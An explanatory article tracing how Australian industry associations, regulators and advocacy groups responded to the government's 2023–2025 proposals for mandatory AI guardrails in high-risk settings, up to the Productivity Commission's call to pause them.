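# Industry lobbying on Australia's mandatory AI guardrails

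## June 2023 to September 2024: the guardrails proposal and the first industry responses

In September 2024 the Australian Government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", legal duties for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence where it could do serious harm. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set them out after more than a year of consultation. Australia had no general AI statute at the time. It relied on laws that apply whatever technology is used, such as privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law, and on sector rules for products such as medical devices and cars. Government and industry disagreed over whether these were enough and what kind of law should fill any gaps. In December 2025 the government dropped the guardrails and chose to rely on existing law.

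Four associations made much of industry's case. The Tech Council of Australia represents technology companies, from business software and financial technology firms to venture capital funds and digital platforms. It counted more than 160 members in its submission to the *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). The Business Council of Australia represents large companies across the economy. The Digital Industry Group (DIGI) represents online platforms, including Google and Meta. The Australian Information Industry Association described itself in a release (AIIA, 2024) as the national peak body (the Australian term for a group that represents an industry to government) for the technology sector.

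The industry associations have overlapping memberships. Google and Microsoft both belong to the Tech Council, as InnovationAus reported in *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*. Google is also a member of DIGI, and both companies have been members of the AIIA. They can make their case both directly and through their associations.

### The 2023 consultation

The department (DISR) opened its first consultation on 1 June 2023 under Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science in the Labor government. In its discussion paper, it asked whether Australia had the right arrangements for governing AI and sketched an approach in which obligations would rise with the level of risk. iTnews, in *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, gave late July as the deadline, but the consultation ran until 4 August. DISR received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, according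 to its notice *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. Virtual town halls drew 345 people, and more than 200 attended roundtables.

The Tech Council of Australia responded on the day of the launch. Kate Pounder, then its chief executive, said it was a common misconception that AI in Australia was unregulated. She welcomed Husic's plan to assess existing laws for gaps first. She also thought it was time to discuss whether Australia needed stronger governance.

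The council accepted in its submission that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary, InnovationAus reported, but called a single AI Act counterproductive for a technology with so many products and uses. It said that adding AI-specific rules to technology-neutral law could cause confusion and, if copyright law also became more restrictive, "would risk driving capability and investment offshore". The council also opposed a single AI regulator because it could draw expertise away from the rest of government. It proposed a body of technical, legal, academic and industry experts to help existing regulators interpret the law. Those regulators could then concentrate on higher-risk uses, such as facial recognition and public-facing government services.

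By October 2023 the Tech Council of Australia was comparing AI to manufacturing in the twentieth century. It told the New South Wales inquiry that AI, like manufacturing, was a set of practices that yields many products for many settings. The council argued that governments had never tried to write one law for manufacturing, so they should not write one for AI. In the same submission, it said there were gaps in the current rules. It said that regulators had not explained how existing laws applied to AI or how they would enforce them, that nobody had settled who in the supply chain was responsible when a system failed, and that privacy and copyright law had fallen behind international norms.

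The Business Council made a similar argument in its August 2023 submission, which it later attached to its letter to the *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). It said the problem was poor understanding of existing laws, and its first recommendation was that regulators, companies and academics write guidance together. It argued that if the government did legislate, a single AI Act was unlikely to work because it would be too broad and would overlap with other rules. It said the first step should be to encourage organisations to disclose how they govern their own use of AI, following the model of modern slavery reporting.

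It warned against copying the European Union, whose AI Act was still under negotiation, and argued that the EU's earlier data protection law had cut innovation and jobs, especially at smaller firms. It also criticised DISR's draft risk categories. These put self-driving vehicles in the high-risk group, although mines and farms had run them safely for years, and attached training and explanation requirements to low-risk uses such as computer chess.

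Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services made narrower requests. The law firm HSF Kramer, which had also lodged a submission, compared a sample of the 448 published responses. Google wanted regulation weighted by the severity and likelihood of harm, with human involvement in high-risk practices and notices telling people about them. Amazon Web Services supported a risk-based approach and suggested defining AI by the technology's unique attributes. Microsoft wanted tighter definitions of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, to reflect that they are a narrow class and do not reach users directly. Google had also argued for a copyright exception that would let developers mine websites for training material.

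Other companies were less wary of new rules. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, favoured voluntary commitments in the short term but recommended registration and licensing for future generations of foundation models. The software company Atlassian expected a mix of binding and non-binding rules to work best. National Australia Bank accepted AI-specific regulation only where existing law left a material risk uncovered.

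In 2023, Microsoft and the Tech Council published a forecast that generative AI could add between $45 billion and $115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030. The Business Council cited it in its submission, DISR repeated it in the proposals paper, and Husic used the upper figure when he launched that paper.

### The interim response and the expert group

On 17 January 2024 the Australian Government published its first conclusions in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. But industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or an AI Act.

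The government found that existing laws probably did not do enough to prevent AI harms before they occurred. Submitters had identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need updating or clarification. The government committed to consulting on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, but did not decide whether to introduce them by amending existing laws or creating a new one. It intended to let low-risk uses continue largely unimpeded. In the meantime, DISR would set up a temporary expert group to advise on the options, and the National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes AI adoption, would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard.

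Technology groups mostly welcomed the response, though many thought the government was moving too slowly, according to Information Age's *Industry reacts to govt's safe AI plan*. Pounder supported the voluntary standard and again argued for relying on existing regulators. She told SmartCompany that health regulators had dealt with new technology for decades and that "letting them continue to do their jobs" was probably the best way to keep medical products safe. She also wanted industry expertise on the new group. Capital Brief's *Australia is considering mandatory regulation for use of AI* cited an AIIA report in which 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI and 71% believed the government needed to put guardrails in place.

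The expert group had members from law, ethics and technology, as well as expertise in First Nations values. The AIIA took an active part. The group agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that warrant a specific regulatory response, and DISR relied on that advice in the proposals paper.

### What DISR proposed

Husic released the paper on 5 September 2024 and opened four weeks of consultation. DISR divided the duties between developers and deployers. Developers are organisations that design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers are organisations that supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside their own business.

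Hiring shows how the division would work. At his *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic gave hiring as a simple example of high risk, because AI tools had discriminated against people by race, gender or age. DISR also classed as high-risk an automated service that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job. The table applies DISR's ten guardrails to a firm that builds such a tool and an employer that uses it.

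| Guardrail | The developer of the screening tool | The employer that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes its governance policies, reporting lines and compliance strategy | Publishes who oversees the tool once it is in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identifies risks, such as bias against women, and reduces them | Follows the developer's instructions and manages the risks of its own hiring process |
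| 3. Data governance | Checks the quality and origin of its training data and stores the data securely | Does the same for any data it adds, such as its past hiring records |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Tests the tool's performance before release and refines it afterwards | Watches the tool in operation for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Designs the tool so that a person can understand its output and intervene | Trains recruiters to interpret the results and judge their quality |
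| 6. Informing people | Builds in labelling for AI-generated content where feasible | Tells applicants that AI is helping to decide on their applications |
| 7. Challenge | Has no separate duty | Sets up a process for rejected applicants to complain |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explains the tool's capabilities, risks and limits to the employer | Reports adverse incidents and new risks to the developer |
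| 9. Records | Documents data, design, training and testing | Documents how it deployed and used the tool |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Shows that the tool meets the guardrails before anyone deploys it | May need a new assessment if it retrains or significantly changes the tool |

The tenth duty would have made the scheme preventive by requiring developers to complete a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the guardrails, before putting a high-risk system on the market. They would then have to repeat the assessment periodically. DISR left open whether the developer, an outside assessor, or a government body or regulator would do the checking.

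The boundary between developer and deployer was also unsettled. An employer that built its own screening tool would have the duties of both. One that bought a model and adjusted it might also become a developer, since DISR's definition included adapting a model. The department asked for views on how much adaptation a deployer should be allowed.

For deciding which uses were high-risk, DISR preferred principles to a fixed list. An organisation would consider the risk of harm to:

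- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, including through defamation, or something similarly significant;
- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive the harm could be. Under this test the CV tool qualifies because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably does not, and neither does unlocking a phone by facial recognition. DISR also invited views on listing specific uses, as the EU and a bill then before Canada's parliament did. A list gives more certainty but can catch harmless uses within a listed field.

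DISR treated general-purpose AI separately, using the term for models that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes, such as the models behind chatbots. It proposed applying the guardrails to all such models, whatever the setting, because nobody can foresee every use. A company whose model powered the CV tool would therefore have its own duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government. DISR also asked whether a narrower trigger for the guardrails would be better, such as a threshold for the computation used in training or the advice of a scientific panel.

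### Three legal routes

The ten duties could have taken legal force in three ways, and DISR published arguments for and against each without choosing one.

**Option 1** would amend existing laws one by one. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and a firm in a single sector would face less duplication. But regulators could adopt the guardrails differently or not at all, and duties that apply before a product reaches the market could exist only where current law allowed them.

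Under **Option 2**, parliament would pass framework legislation, a single law containing the common definitions, the high-risk threshold and the guardrails. It would bind no one until parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would then enforce it with their existing penalties. The definitions would be consistent, but each regulator's jurisdiction would not change.

Under **Option 3**, parliament would pass an AI Act with its own enforceable duties and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where a sector's law already met the standard, that law would take precedence. DISR expected this option to give the fullest coverage and the most consistent enforcement. But it could add complexity and duplicate other obligations unless it was drafted well, and setting up the regulator would take time and money.

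The choice of option mattered most for developers. Many existing laws place obligations on the business that uses an AI system, so an employer using a discriminatory CV tool already had legal duties. Those laws were harder to apply to the firm that built the tool or its underlying model, and DISR warned that Option 2 might not extend obligations to such firms. Only Option 3 was designed to include new powers over them.

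### Industry's first reactions

In January the government was still asking whether there was a case for mandatory guardrails, but by September Husic spoke as though there was one. "We know the job is there," he told reporters, adding that the government would decide on the best legislative approach after the consultation. He would not give a date for the new duties or say whether there would be fines.

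The Tech Council supported him. Damian Kassabgi, its new chief executive, called the paper and the voluntary standard released with it "a crucial step" towards balanced regulation, in a statement that Jones printed in *Neural Notes*, a SmartCompany column. He wanted rules that were compatible with other countries' rules and did not stifle productivity, and he favoured options that drew on "existing, well-established regulators". He did not say which of the three options he preferred, but his position fitted the first two most easily and matched what the council had argued in 2023.

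The council prepared a briefing for its members. The *TCA Summary* was equally supportive but listed as open questions where the thresholds for high risk would lie, whether organisations would assess themselves, and how enforcement would work for businesses using AI models in high-risk settings.

The AIIA urged the government to put the guardrails in place before the next federal election, due by May 2025. Simon Bush, its chief executive, argued that quick enactment would give industry "confidence and certainty", and the association pointed to a 2023 Ipsos survey that found Australians were among the people most nervous about AI. It presented the guardrails as a way to get businesses to adopt AI, at a time when growth was slow and the Treasurer was counting on the technology to raise productivity. It praised the proposed definition of high-risk settings and the ten duties, and expressed no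 preference among the legal routes.

Businesses that sell advice or compliance software also responded favourably. The consulting firm KPMG welcomed the consultation on mandatory rules, and Kristen Migliorini, founder of the compliance start-up KomplyAi, told Jones that some enterprises had resisted change because there was no "stick". The Tech Council scheduled a meeting of its data and AI working group for 10 September to begin drafting a formal submission, due on 4 October.

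## October and November 2024: what industry asked for in its submissions

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024 with about 300 submissions, and Husic released the first 256 on 16 October. Swan's (2024) Sydney Morning Herald report, *Time-Consuming and Costly*, described overwhelming support for regulating AI in high-risk settings but disagreement over how to do it. Human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone AI Act like the EU's. Atlassian and Australia's four largest banks opposed one.

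The public record of the consultation is incomplete. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page, most submitters agreed to publication, but some submissions might be missing because of technical problems. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*, put the number published by 17 October at 275. BSA, an association of software companies also known as The Software Alliance, announced its comments on 3 October in a notice, *Australia* (2024), and the Productivity Commission also lodged a submission. Searches found no submissions from DIGI, Google or Microsoft, and it is unclear whether Meta or Amazon lodged one. The companies' membership of associations is a poor guide to what they wanted, because in 2023 Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each made narrower requests than the associations did.

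### Which legal route

The Tech Council now openly opposed Option 3. Swan reported that it told DISR it did not support an overarching AI Act or a single AI regulator. IBM took the same view outside the consultation. Christina Montgomery, its vice-president for government and regulatory affairs, said in Capital Brief's *Australia doesn't need sweeping new AI laws, IBM says* that existing laws and regulators were "the absolute right place to start", because AI's risks would differ between fields.

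The Business Council of Australia wanted a review before the government chose any route. The council's *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025) says its 2024 submission recommended a transparent and thorough gap analysis of current legislation. The council added in 2025 that framework legislation would be appropriate only if the review produced "clear and compelling evidence" of shortcomings. This put the burden of proof on the government and reopened a question that Husic had treated as settled in September.

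In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the AIIA backed a narrow version of Option 2 and warned against letting it grow into Option 3. It wanted the framework to set principles and outcomes and leave the detail to technical standards. It also asked for this "rather than explicit legislation", so it is unclear how much of the framework would have been legally binding. A month earlier, the AIIA had urged the government to put the guardrails in place before the election and praised the definition of high risk. In October it called the same definition too ambiguous and warned against "a rush into legislation without proper implementation and learning".

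The AIIA based much of its case against Option 3 on flaws in the EU's AI Act. It argued that the EU's definition of AI was loose enough to cover Excel's auto-sum function. It also objected to the EU's use of a training computation threshold, set at 10²⁵ operations, to measure risk, because advances in technology could soon make the number obsolete. These are reasonable criticisms of the EU's drafting, but they have little bearing on the choice between the Australian options. Framework legislation would also need a definition of AI, and DISR had only asked whether a computation threshold would be useful. The AIIA also feared that an AI Act would override existing rules, but under DISR's version a sector's own law would prevail where it already met the standard.

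The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association whose members range from multinationals to family businesses, was more accommodating. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* recommended a blend of Options 1 and 2. The group said a framework would bring consistency, but workplace relations needed separate treatment because federal, state and territory employment laws already interlocked.

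Other business groups accepted some form of new duty. FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk Settings Proposals Paper Submission* called for targeted guardrails that filled gaps without duplicating existing law. AusPayNet, the payments industry body, expressed general support for DISR's framework in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The company directors' institute, AICD (2024), agreed that AI's reach and its unique risks "require careful management".

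### What would count as high-risk

The AIIA pointed out that DISR had not explained whether a system had to meet one or several of the department's principles for judging risk. It argued that if one was enough, the broad principles on human rights and on the economy and society could cover low-risk uses. It proposed a short list of high-risk uses and a "distinctively high bar" based on imminent harm. It also wanted a list of beneficial uses, such as cybersecurity, that would be exempt from the guardrails.

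The test of imminent harm would have shrunk the scheme considerably. The AIIA accepted four examples of high-risk use:

- systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities;
- social scoring that decides access to services;
- predictive policing based solely on profiling;
- emotion recognition used to punish workers or students.

The EU bans versions of all four. Swan listed manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and emotion recognition at work or in education among the EU's prohibitions. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* records that in evidence to a Senate inquiry into AI, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, named social scoring and crime prediction based solely on profiling among them. The AIIA's examples of high risk were therefore close to what the EU considers unacceptable. The AIIA did not include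 hiring, which Husic had used to explain the guardrails. A CV-screening tool that discriminates does its damage over many applications and might never pose an imminent threat to anyone.

Ai Group supported the principles but wanted worked examples. It also disliked classing each use as either high-risk or not, and suggested graded ratings like Australia's bushfire danger ratings. The Business Council of Australia said in 2025 that regulation should focus on high-risk applications that organisations identified themselves.

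The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, financial services and markets, shared the complaint about vagueness. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC said it could not tell how the principles would apply to a system that helped decide someone's creditworthiness but did not make the decision alone. But ASIC wanted more detail so that the guardrails would clearly cover finance. It named credit scoring, retirement savings advice and trading algorithms as settings where AI could be high-risk, and noted that the EU's law explicitly lists certain credit and insurance systems.

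ASIC also raised a difficulty with self-identification. Several firms might each rate a trading model as low-risk, but if they all relied on similar models or data, they could act alike and destabilise a market, a risk that no single firm is well placed to see.

### General-purpose models

DISR's proposal to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model divided business groups. The AIIA opposed it, arguing that many uses of such models, including customer service chatbots, were harmless and that early regulation could stifle innovation. Ai Group called the proposal "understandable given their potential for unforeseen risks" and asked for clearer indicators of which models were high-risk. The Business Council of Australia argued in 2025 that Australia should regulate risky applications and not follow the EU in placing duties on the underlying models.

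The University of Sydney also raised the objection about harmless uses. It said it ran several chatbots and agents, built on general-purpose models, that were not risky enough to need legislation. It asked whether DISR meant to cover all systems built on these models or only the models themselves. The answer would greatly affect costs, because duties limited to the models would fall on their developers, while duties covering every product built on them would also reach many ordinary businesses, such as shops with chatbots.

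The AIIA believed that its combination of principles and a short list was flexible enough to catch dangerous uses of general-purpose models. ASIC instead supported applying the guardrails to all such models, because a criterion based on foreseeable use in a particular setting was unlikely to work for a model whose uses nobody could foresee. This argument is strongest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which the Senate inquiry's chapter on regulation described as having capabilities that could help someone design chemical weapons or exploit flaws in safety-critical software. A criterion based on use would apply only once somebody had put the model to a known purpose, whereas DISR wanted developers to test for such capabilities in advance.

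### Who should enforce the duties

Industry's preference for existing regulators was closely tied to its opposition to an AI Act. The Tech Council told DISR that a new regulator would be "time-consuming and costly", according to Swan. The council expected a single body to concentrate expertise and discourage other agencies from building their own. The AIIA asked for "an effective regulatory body or mechanism" that would balance innovation with consumer safety and consult industry, but did not say whether this should be a new organisation.

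Consumer advocates wanted a dedicated enforcer. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) backed Option 3 with an independent, well-resourced regulator in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). ACCAN saw an Act as a baseline to which parliament could add rules for particular sectors. The consumer organisation CHOICE asked for an AI Commissioner in its *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), as did the progressive think tank Per Capita in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024).

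ASIC was closer to industry on this point. It preferred Options 1 and 2 because they would use existing regulators' knowledge of their industries and keep responsibilities clear, and it thought Option 2 was the more likely of the two to give a consistent baseline. It feared that a new regulator would confuse businesses subject to several regimes and consumers looking for redress. ASIC had an interest in the outcome, since a new regulator's remit would overlap with its own. Still, its submission is good evidence that the case against Option 3 was more than a way for companies to avoid regulation. ASIC supported mandatory guardrails, wanted penalties that went "beyond the cost of doing business", and conceded that an AI Act would probably fix gaps in coverage and jurisdiction that its preferred options might leave.

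### Would the guardrails have cost too much?

The associations' main practical objection was the cost of compliance, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. Ai Group expected that small firms would hire compliance officers or consultants with money they could have spent on research or expansion. It also worried that continuous monitoring would tie AI suppliers to their customers for longer than usual, which could deter small firms from building AI. The AIIA objected most to outside audits, extensive documentation and the disclosure of training data.

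Neither association gave a cost in dollars or estimated how many small firms would have a high-risk system, although the guardrails applied only to those systems and to general-purpose models. The Tech Council called setting up a regulator "costly", but that is mainly an expense for government. The submissions show that the duties would take time and money, but without figures on cost and the number of firms affected, they do not show that the burden would outweigh the harm prevented.

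Firms that followed the government's voluntary safety standard, which the Tech Council of Australia had welcomed in September, would have faced some of the cost anyway. Nine of the standard's ten guardrails match the mandatory ones almost word for word, including those on testing and record keeping. The tenth asks organisations to engage with the people their systems affect, whereas the mandatory tenth requires a conformity assessment. For a deployer already following the standard, the main additions would have been that assessment and the prospect of enforcement. Developers had more reason to worry, because the National AI Centre had aimed the first version of the standard at deployers.

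On conformity assessment, the AIIA said that no country, including Australia, had a mature system for auditing AI, because there were no agreed professional standards for auditors and no body to enforce them. Compulsory outside audits could therefore have delayed products while firms looked for qualified auditors. But DISR had left open whether developers could assess themselves, which the AIIA wanted for firms able to do so. The AIIA also asked DISR to align the assessments with international standards so that companies would not have to repeat them for each country.

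The AIIA's objection to disclosing training data is harder to accept in full. It argued that datasets were trade secrets and that a deployer would learn more from testing a model's outputs. Testing may show an employer whether a screening tool works, but it does not help people who are worried about their personal data, or writers and photographers who want to know whether a developer used their work. The latter was a central concern of MEAA, the union for journalists and artists. When the Senate committee asked Amazon whether it trained models on material from Prime Video, Kindle and Audible, the company replied that it did not disclose specific sources. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007 but did not answer whether it used private messages.

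ASIC gave the clearest evidence of duplication. Licensed financial firms must already manage risk, assign accountability, run complaints procedures and belong to an external dispute resolution scheme, so several guardrails would have duplicated duties that banks already had. ASIC wanted DISR to reconcile the two sets of duties and was just as concerned that the new ones might be weaker. For example, DISR proposed that organisations make their "best efforts" to tell people about AI, but the existing ban on misleading representations sets a higher standard.

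In their 2024 submissions, the associations objected to the burden of the guardrails, but most of the remedies they proposed would have redesigned the duties rather than removed them. Ai Group asked for grants, templates, simpler reporting and a phased start, and listed benefits for small firms that complied, such as greater customer trust and easier access to foreign markets. The AIIA suggested tax relief, lighter initial duties for small technology firms, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products before meeting every rule.

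### Did existing law already cover the problem?

The argument that existing law was enough was a greater threat to the guardrails, because if it was right, there was little need for them. DIGI had made a version of this argument to the Senate inquiry. According to McGrath and Reynolds' *Dissenting report*, DIGI told the committee that "many uses of AI systems in Australia are already subject to regulatory frameworks" and urged the government to consider clarifying and strengthening those frameworks before passing any AI-specific law.

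The Business Council of Australia wrote in 2025 that applying existing legislation, such as consumer law and sector rules, solved "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential issues. It cited page 22 of the transcript of the Senate committee's hearing on 21 May 2024, more than three months before DISR published the proposals paper. The council did not name the speaker, list the issues or describe a method for counting them, so the number is best read as a rough estimate.

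The council also undercut the figure on the next page of the same report, where it said that the government had not yet adequately reviewed existing law for AI-related gaps. Without that review, nobody could say with confidence what share of the problems the law covered. Even if the estimate was right, a count of issues doesn't measure how serious the remaining fifth would be.

Several submitters thought the gaps in current law were real. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the proposals paper "thoughtfully prepared" and summarised its premise that current law might not adequately remedy the harms of AI. Angus, Bailo, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), a group of thirteen academics, went further and agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.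 The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended Option 3.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a law can prohibit a harm without giving anyone a practical way to prevent or prove it. For example, anti-discrimination law already covers an employer's use of the CV tool, but a rejected applicant may be unable to find out how the tool reached its result. The Law Council raised a similar concern with the Senate inquiry about government decisions made by systems whose logic nobody can trace. ASIC saw likely gaps mainly at the development stage, before any consumer or job applicant is involved, so it supported preventive duties even though it preferred to work through existing regulators.

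Consumer groups also objected that the general laws were themselves weak. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC 2024) called the guardrails and an AI Act "steps in the right direction" but said that Australia also needed to reform its consumer and privacy laws, starting with a ban on unfair trading. On this view, better enforcement of current law would leave some people unprotected whether or not AI was involved.

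The Business Council's request for a gap analysis was nonetheless reasonable. The government had so far relied on submitters to suggest which laws might need changing, instead of reviewing the law systematically. A systematic review would have tested both industry's argument and the government's.

### The Senate committee's report

In late November 2024 the Senate committee tabled its 222-page report, which made 13 recommendations, according to Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). Two Coalition senators, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, dissented. They relied in part on submissions from DIGI and the Governance Institute of Australia, which had named corporate, privacy and consumer law as frameworks that the government could adapt to AI.

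In *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Senate committee's majority called for a standalone law on high-risk AI, an approach that the Tech Council, the AIIA and the large banks had opposed. Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator, chaired the committee, so the government now had a recommendation for an AI Act from within its own party.

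## 2025: the productivity campaign and the decision to drop the guardrails

In January 2025, Husic said the government was in "the final stages" of developing the guardrails (Evans, 2025, *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI*), but it did not legislate before the election. Labor won a second term in May, but Husic lost his place in the ministry. *Split in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Abandon AI Laws* (Sakkal, 2025) attributes his removal to factional politics. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio.

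### Advice to the new minister

The department's advice stayed the same after the change of minister. On 5 June Ayres was due to meet Kassabgi and Scott Farquhar, the Atlassian co-founder who chaired the Tech Council of Australia. In a brief released the following year, *Meeting with Scott Farquhar, Chair of the Tech Council of Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), officials told Ayres that the council thought existing regulation was sufficient and that business groups expected the government to identify gaps before considering reform. "This argument is a tactic to delay consideration of regulatory reform," they wrote. They considered current law a confusing patchwork that stifled innovation and left consumers and courts to resolve harms afterwards.

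The officials gave no evidence of a motive, and a gap analysis can be worth doing even if it also causes delay. But the brief is good evidence that DISR still wanted reform a month after the election.

Officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expected similar pressure from OpenAI. In a brief for a meeting on 3 June with Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, they warned that he might describe the guardrails as a potential barrier to investment. Kwon was promoting OpenAI for Countries, a programme of data-centre partnerships with governments. OpenAI had recommended licensing future models in 2023, but the officials noted that it now strongly supported the United States government's deregulatory agenda and had criticised the EU's AI Act. The brief does not establish what Kwon said at the meeting.

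### The innovation argument

The Business Council published *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* the same month, which proposed 16 actions to make Australia a global leader in AI by 2028. The council argued that productivity had languished for decades, that AI was the best chance in a generation to lift it, and that premature or ambiguous rules would deter investment. It also repeated its call for a gap analysis.

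The council's main evidence came from Europe. It blamed approval processes and outside audits under the EU's AI Act for slow product launches, and wrote that Meta's Llama 4 models "were delayed by 18 months in the EU compared to the US". Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months before the council's report, so nobody could yet have observed an 18-month delay. The audits are also an unlikely cause, because the EU's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect. The council's other example, Apple's AI features, involved the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

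The Business Council of Australia also cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which found that heavy regulation had held back AI adoption and investment in digital infrastructure. The report is better evidence, but it concerns the EU's rules as a whole, so it gives little indication of what ten duties on high-risk and general-purpose AI would have cost Australia.

The council repeated the 2023 forecast by Microsoft and the Tech Council that generative AI could add $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030, and tied the higher figure to faster adoption. In August the Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion over the next decade, as Michael West Media's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud* (2025) reported. The $115 billion and $116 billion figures are easy to confuse, but the first is a yearly amount for generative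 AI and the second is a ten-year total for all AI.

If the Commission's figure is a ten-year total, it averages less than $12 billion a year, about a tenth of the Tech Council's upper estimate. But according to Evans, the Commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over the decade, and 4.3 per cent of an economy of roughly $2.7 trillion is about $116 billion, so the figure may be the extra output in a single year once the decade is over. If so, the Tech Council's best outcome is similar in size but arrives about five years sooner. The Commission stressed the uncertainty, with possible gains ranging from 0.05 per cent to 1.3 percentage points a year.

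Neither figure, as the council and the press presented it, measures the difference between an economy with guardrails and one without them. Estimating the cost of regulation from either figure would require knowing how much the guardrails would slow AI adoption.

Investors told the Commission that the government's slow response had led to a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Business Council warned that investment would stagnate while the regulatory question was unsettled. Either enacting or dropping the guardrails would settle it. Regulation can plausibly slow innovation, but the council's evidence did not show that these guardrails would slow it much.

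### The Productivity Commission's call for a pause

The Productivity Commission, which does not sell AI products, gave industry's position its most authoritative support. In an interim report in early August, it recommended that the government review existing law for gaps and pause the guardrails until the review was finished. It wanted technology-specific regulation only "as a last resort", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*. It also objected that DISR had not separated high-risk uses already covered by existing law from those that were not, according to the law firm Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025).

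Most of this view was older than the 2025 campaign. In the Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its October submission to DISR, the Commission had already ruled out an AI Act. It proposed a sequence of steps:

1. Check whether existing law and regulators deal adequately with a risk.
2. If they do not, clarify or amend the law and give regulators the resources to enforce it.
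3. Consider new regulation only if gaps remain and the benefits would exceed the costs.

The sequence came from research the Commission published in January 2024, eight months before DISR proposed the guardrails. The submission did not rule out framework legislation if it proved more consistent than amending laws one by one.

The Commission also wanted governments to judge AI against what would happen without it. It argued that a self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver, not with a world without road deaths. The CV-screening tool would likewise be compared with human recruiters, who are also biased. That comparison is reasonable for a single employer, but a tool sold to hundreds of employers can repeat the same mistake across a whole job market.

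For general-purpose models, the Commission preferred to wait and address real risks as they emerged. This avoids rules against harms that never happen, but it means acting after some people have already been hurt, which DISR had designed the guardrails to prevent.

### The roundtable and the split in Labor

The report came out two weeks before an economic roundtable that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had called to find ways to raise productivity. In *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, the Business Council of Australia claimed that nearly 30 industry groups backed the Commission's approach. The groups' agenda was much wider than AI. On 18 August the Alliance of Industry Associations (2025), whose members represented farmers, pharmacies, universities and investors as well as business, called for less red tape, faster planning approvals and tax reform.

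Unions wanted an AI Act and protection against job losses. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) demanded a law to stop businesses using AI unless they had reached an agreement with their workers. MEAA, the media union, rejected the proposed pause, according to techpartner.news' *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, accused the Commission of following President Trump's deregulation of AI, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Commission had ruled out an AI Act a month before Trump won the 2024 election, which weakens that accusation.

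Labor MPs were divided as well. Husic, now a backbencher, publicly supported an AI Act. He told Sakkal that it was better to set a solid framework at the start than to take a "Whac-A-Mole regulatory approach" to each new problem. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model, which she thought would stifle a local industry before it existed.

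Other opponents argued that an Australian law would achieve little because the major AI developers were overseas. This is a serious problem for duties on developers, but much less of one for duties on deployers, because the employers, banks and hospitals that use AI on Australians are mostly within reach of Australian law.

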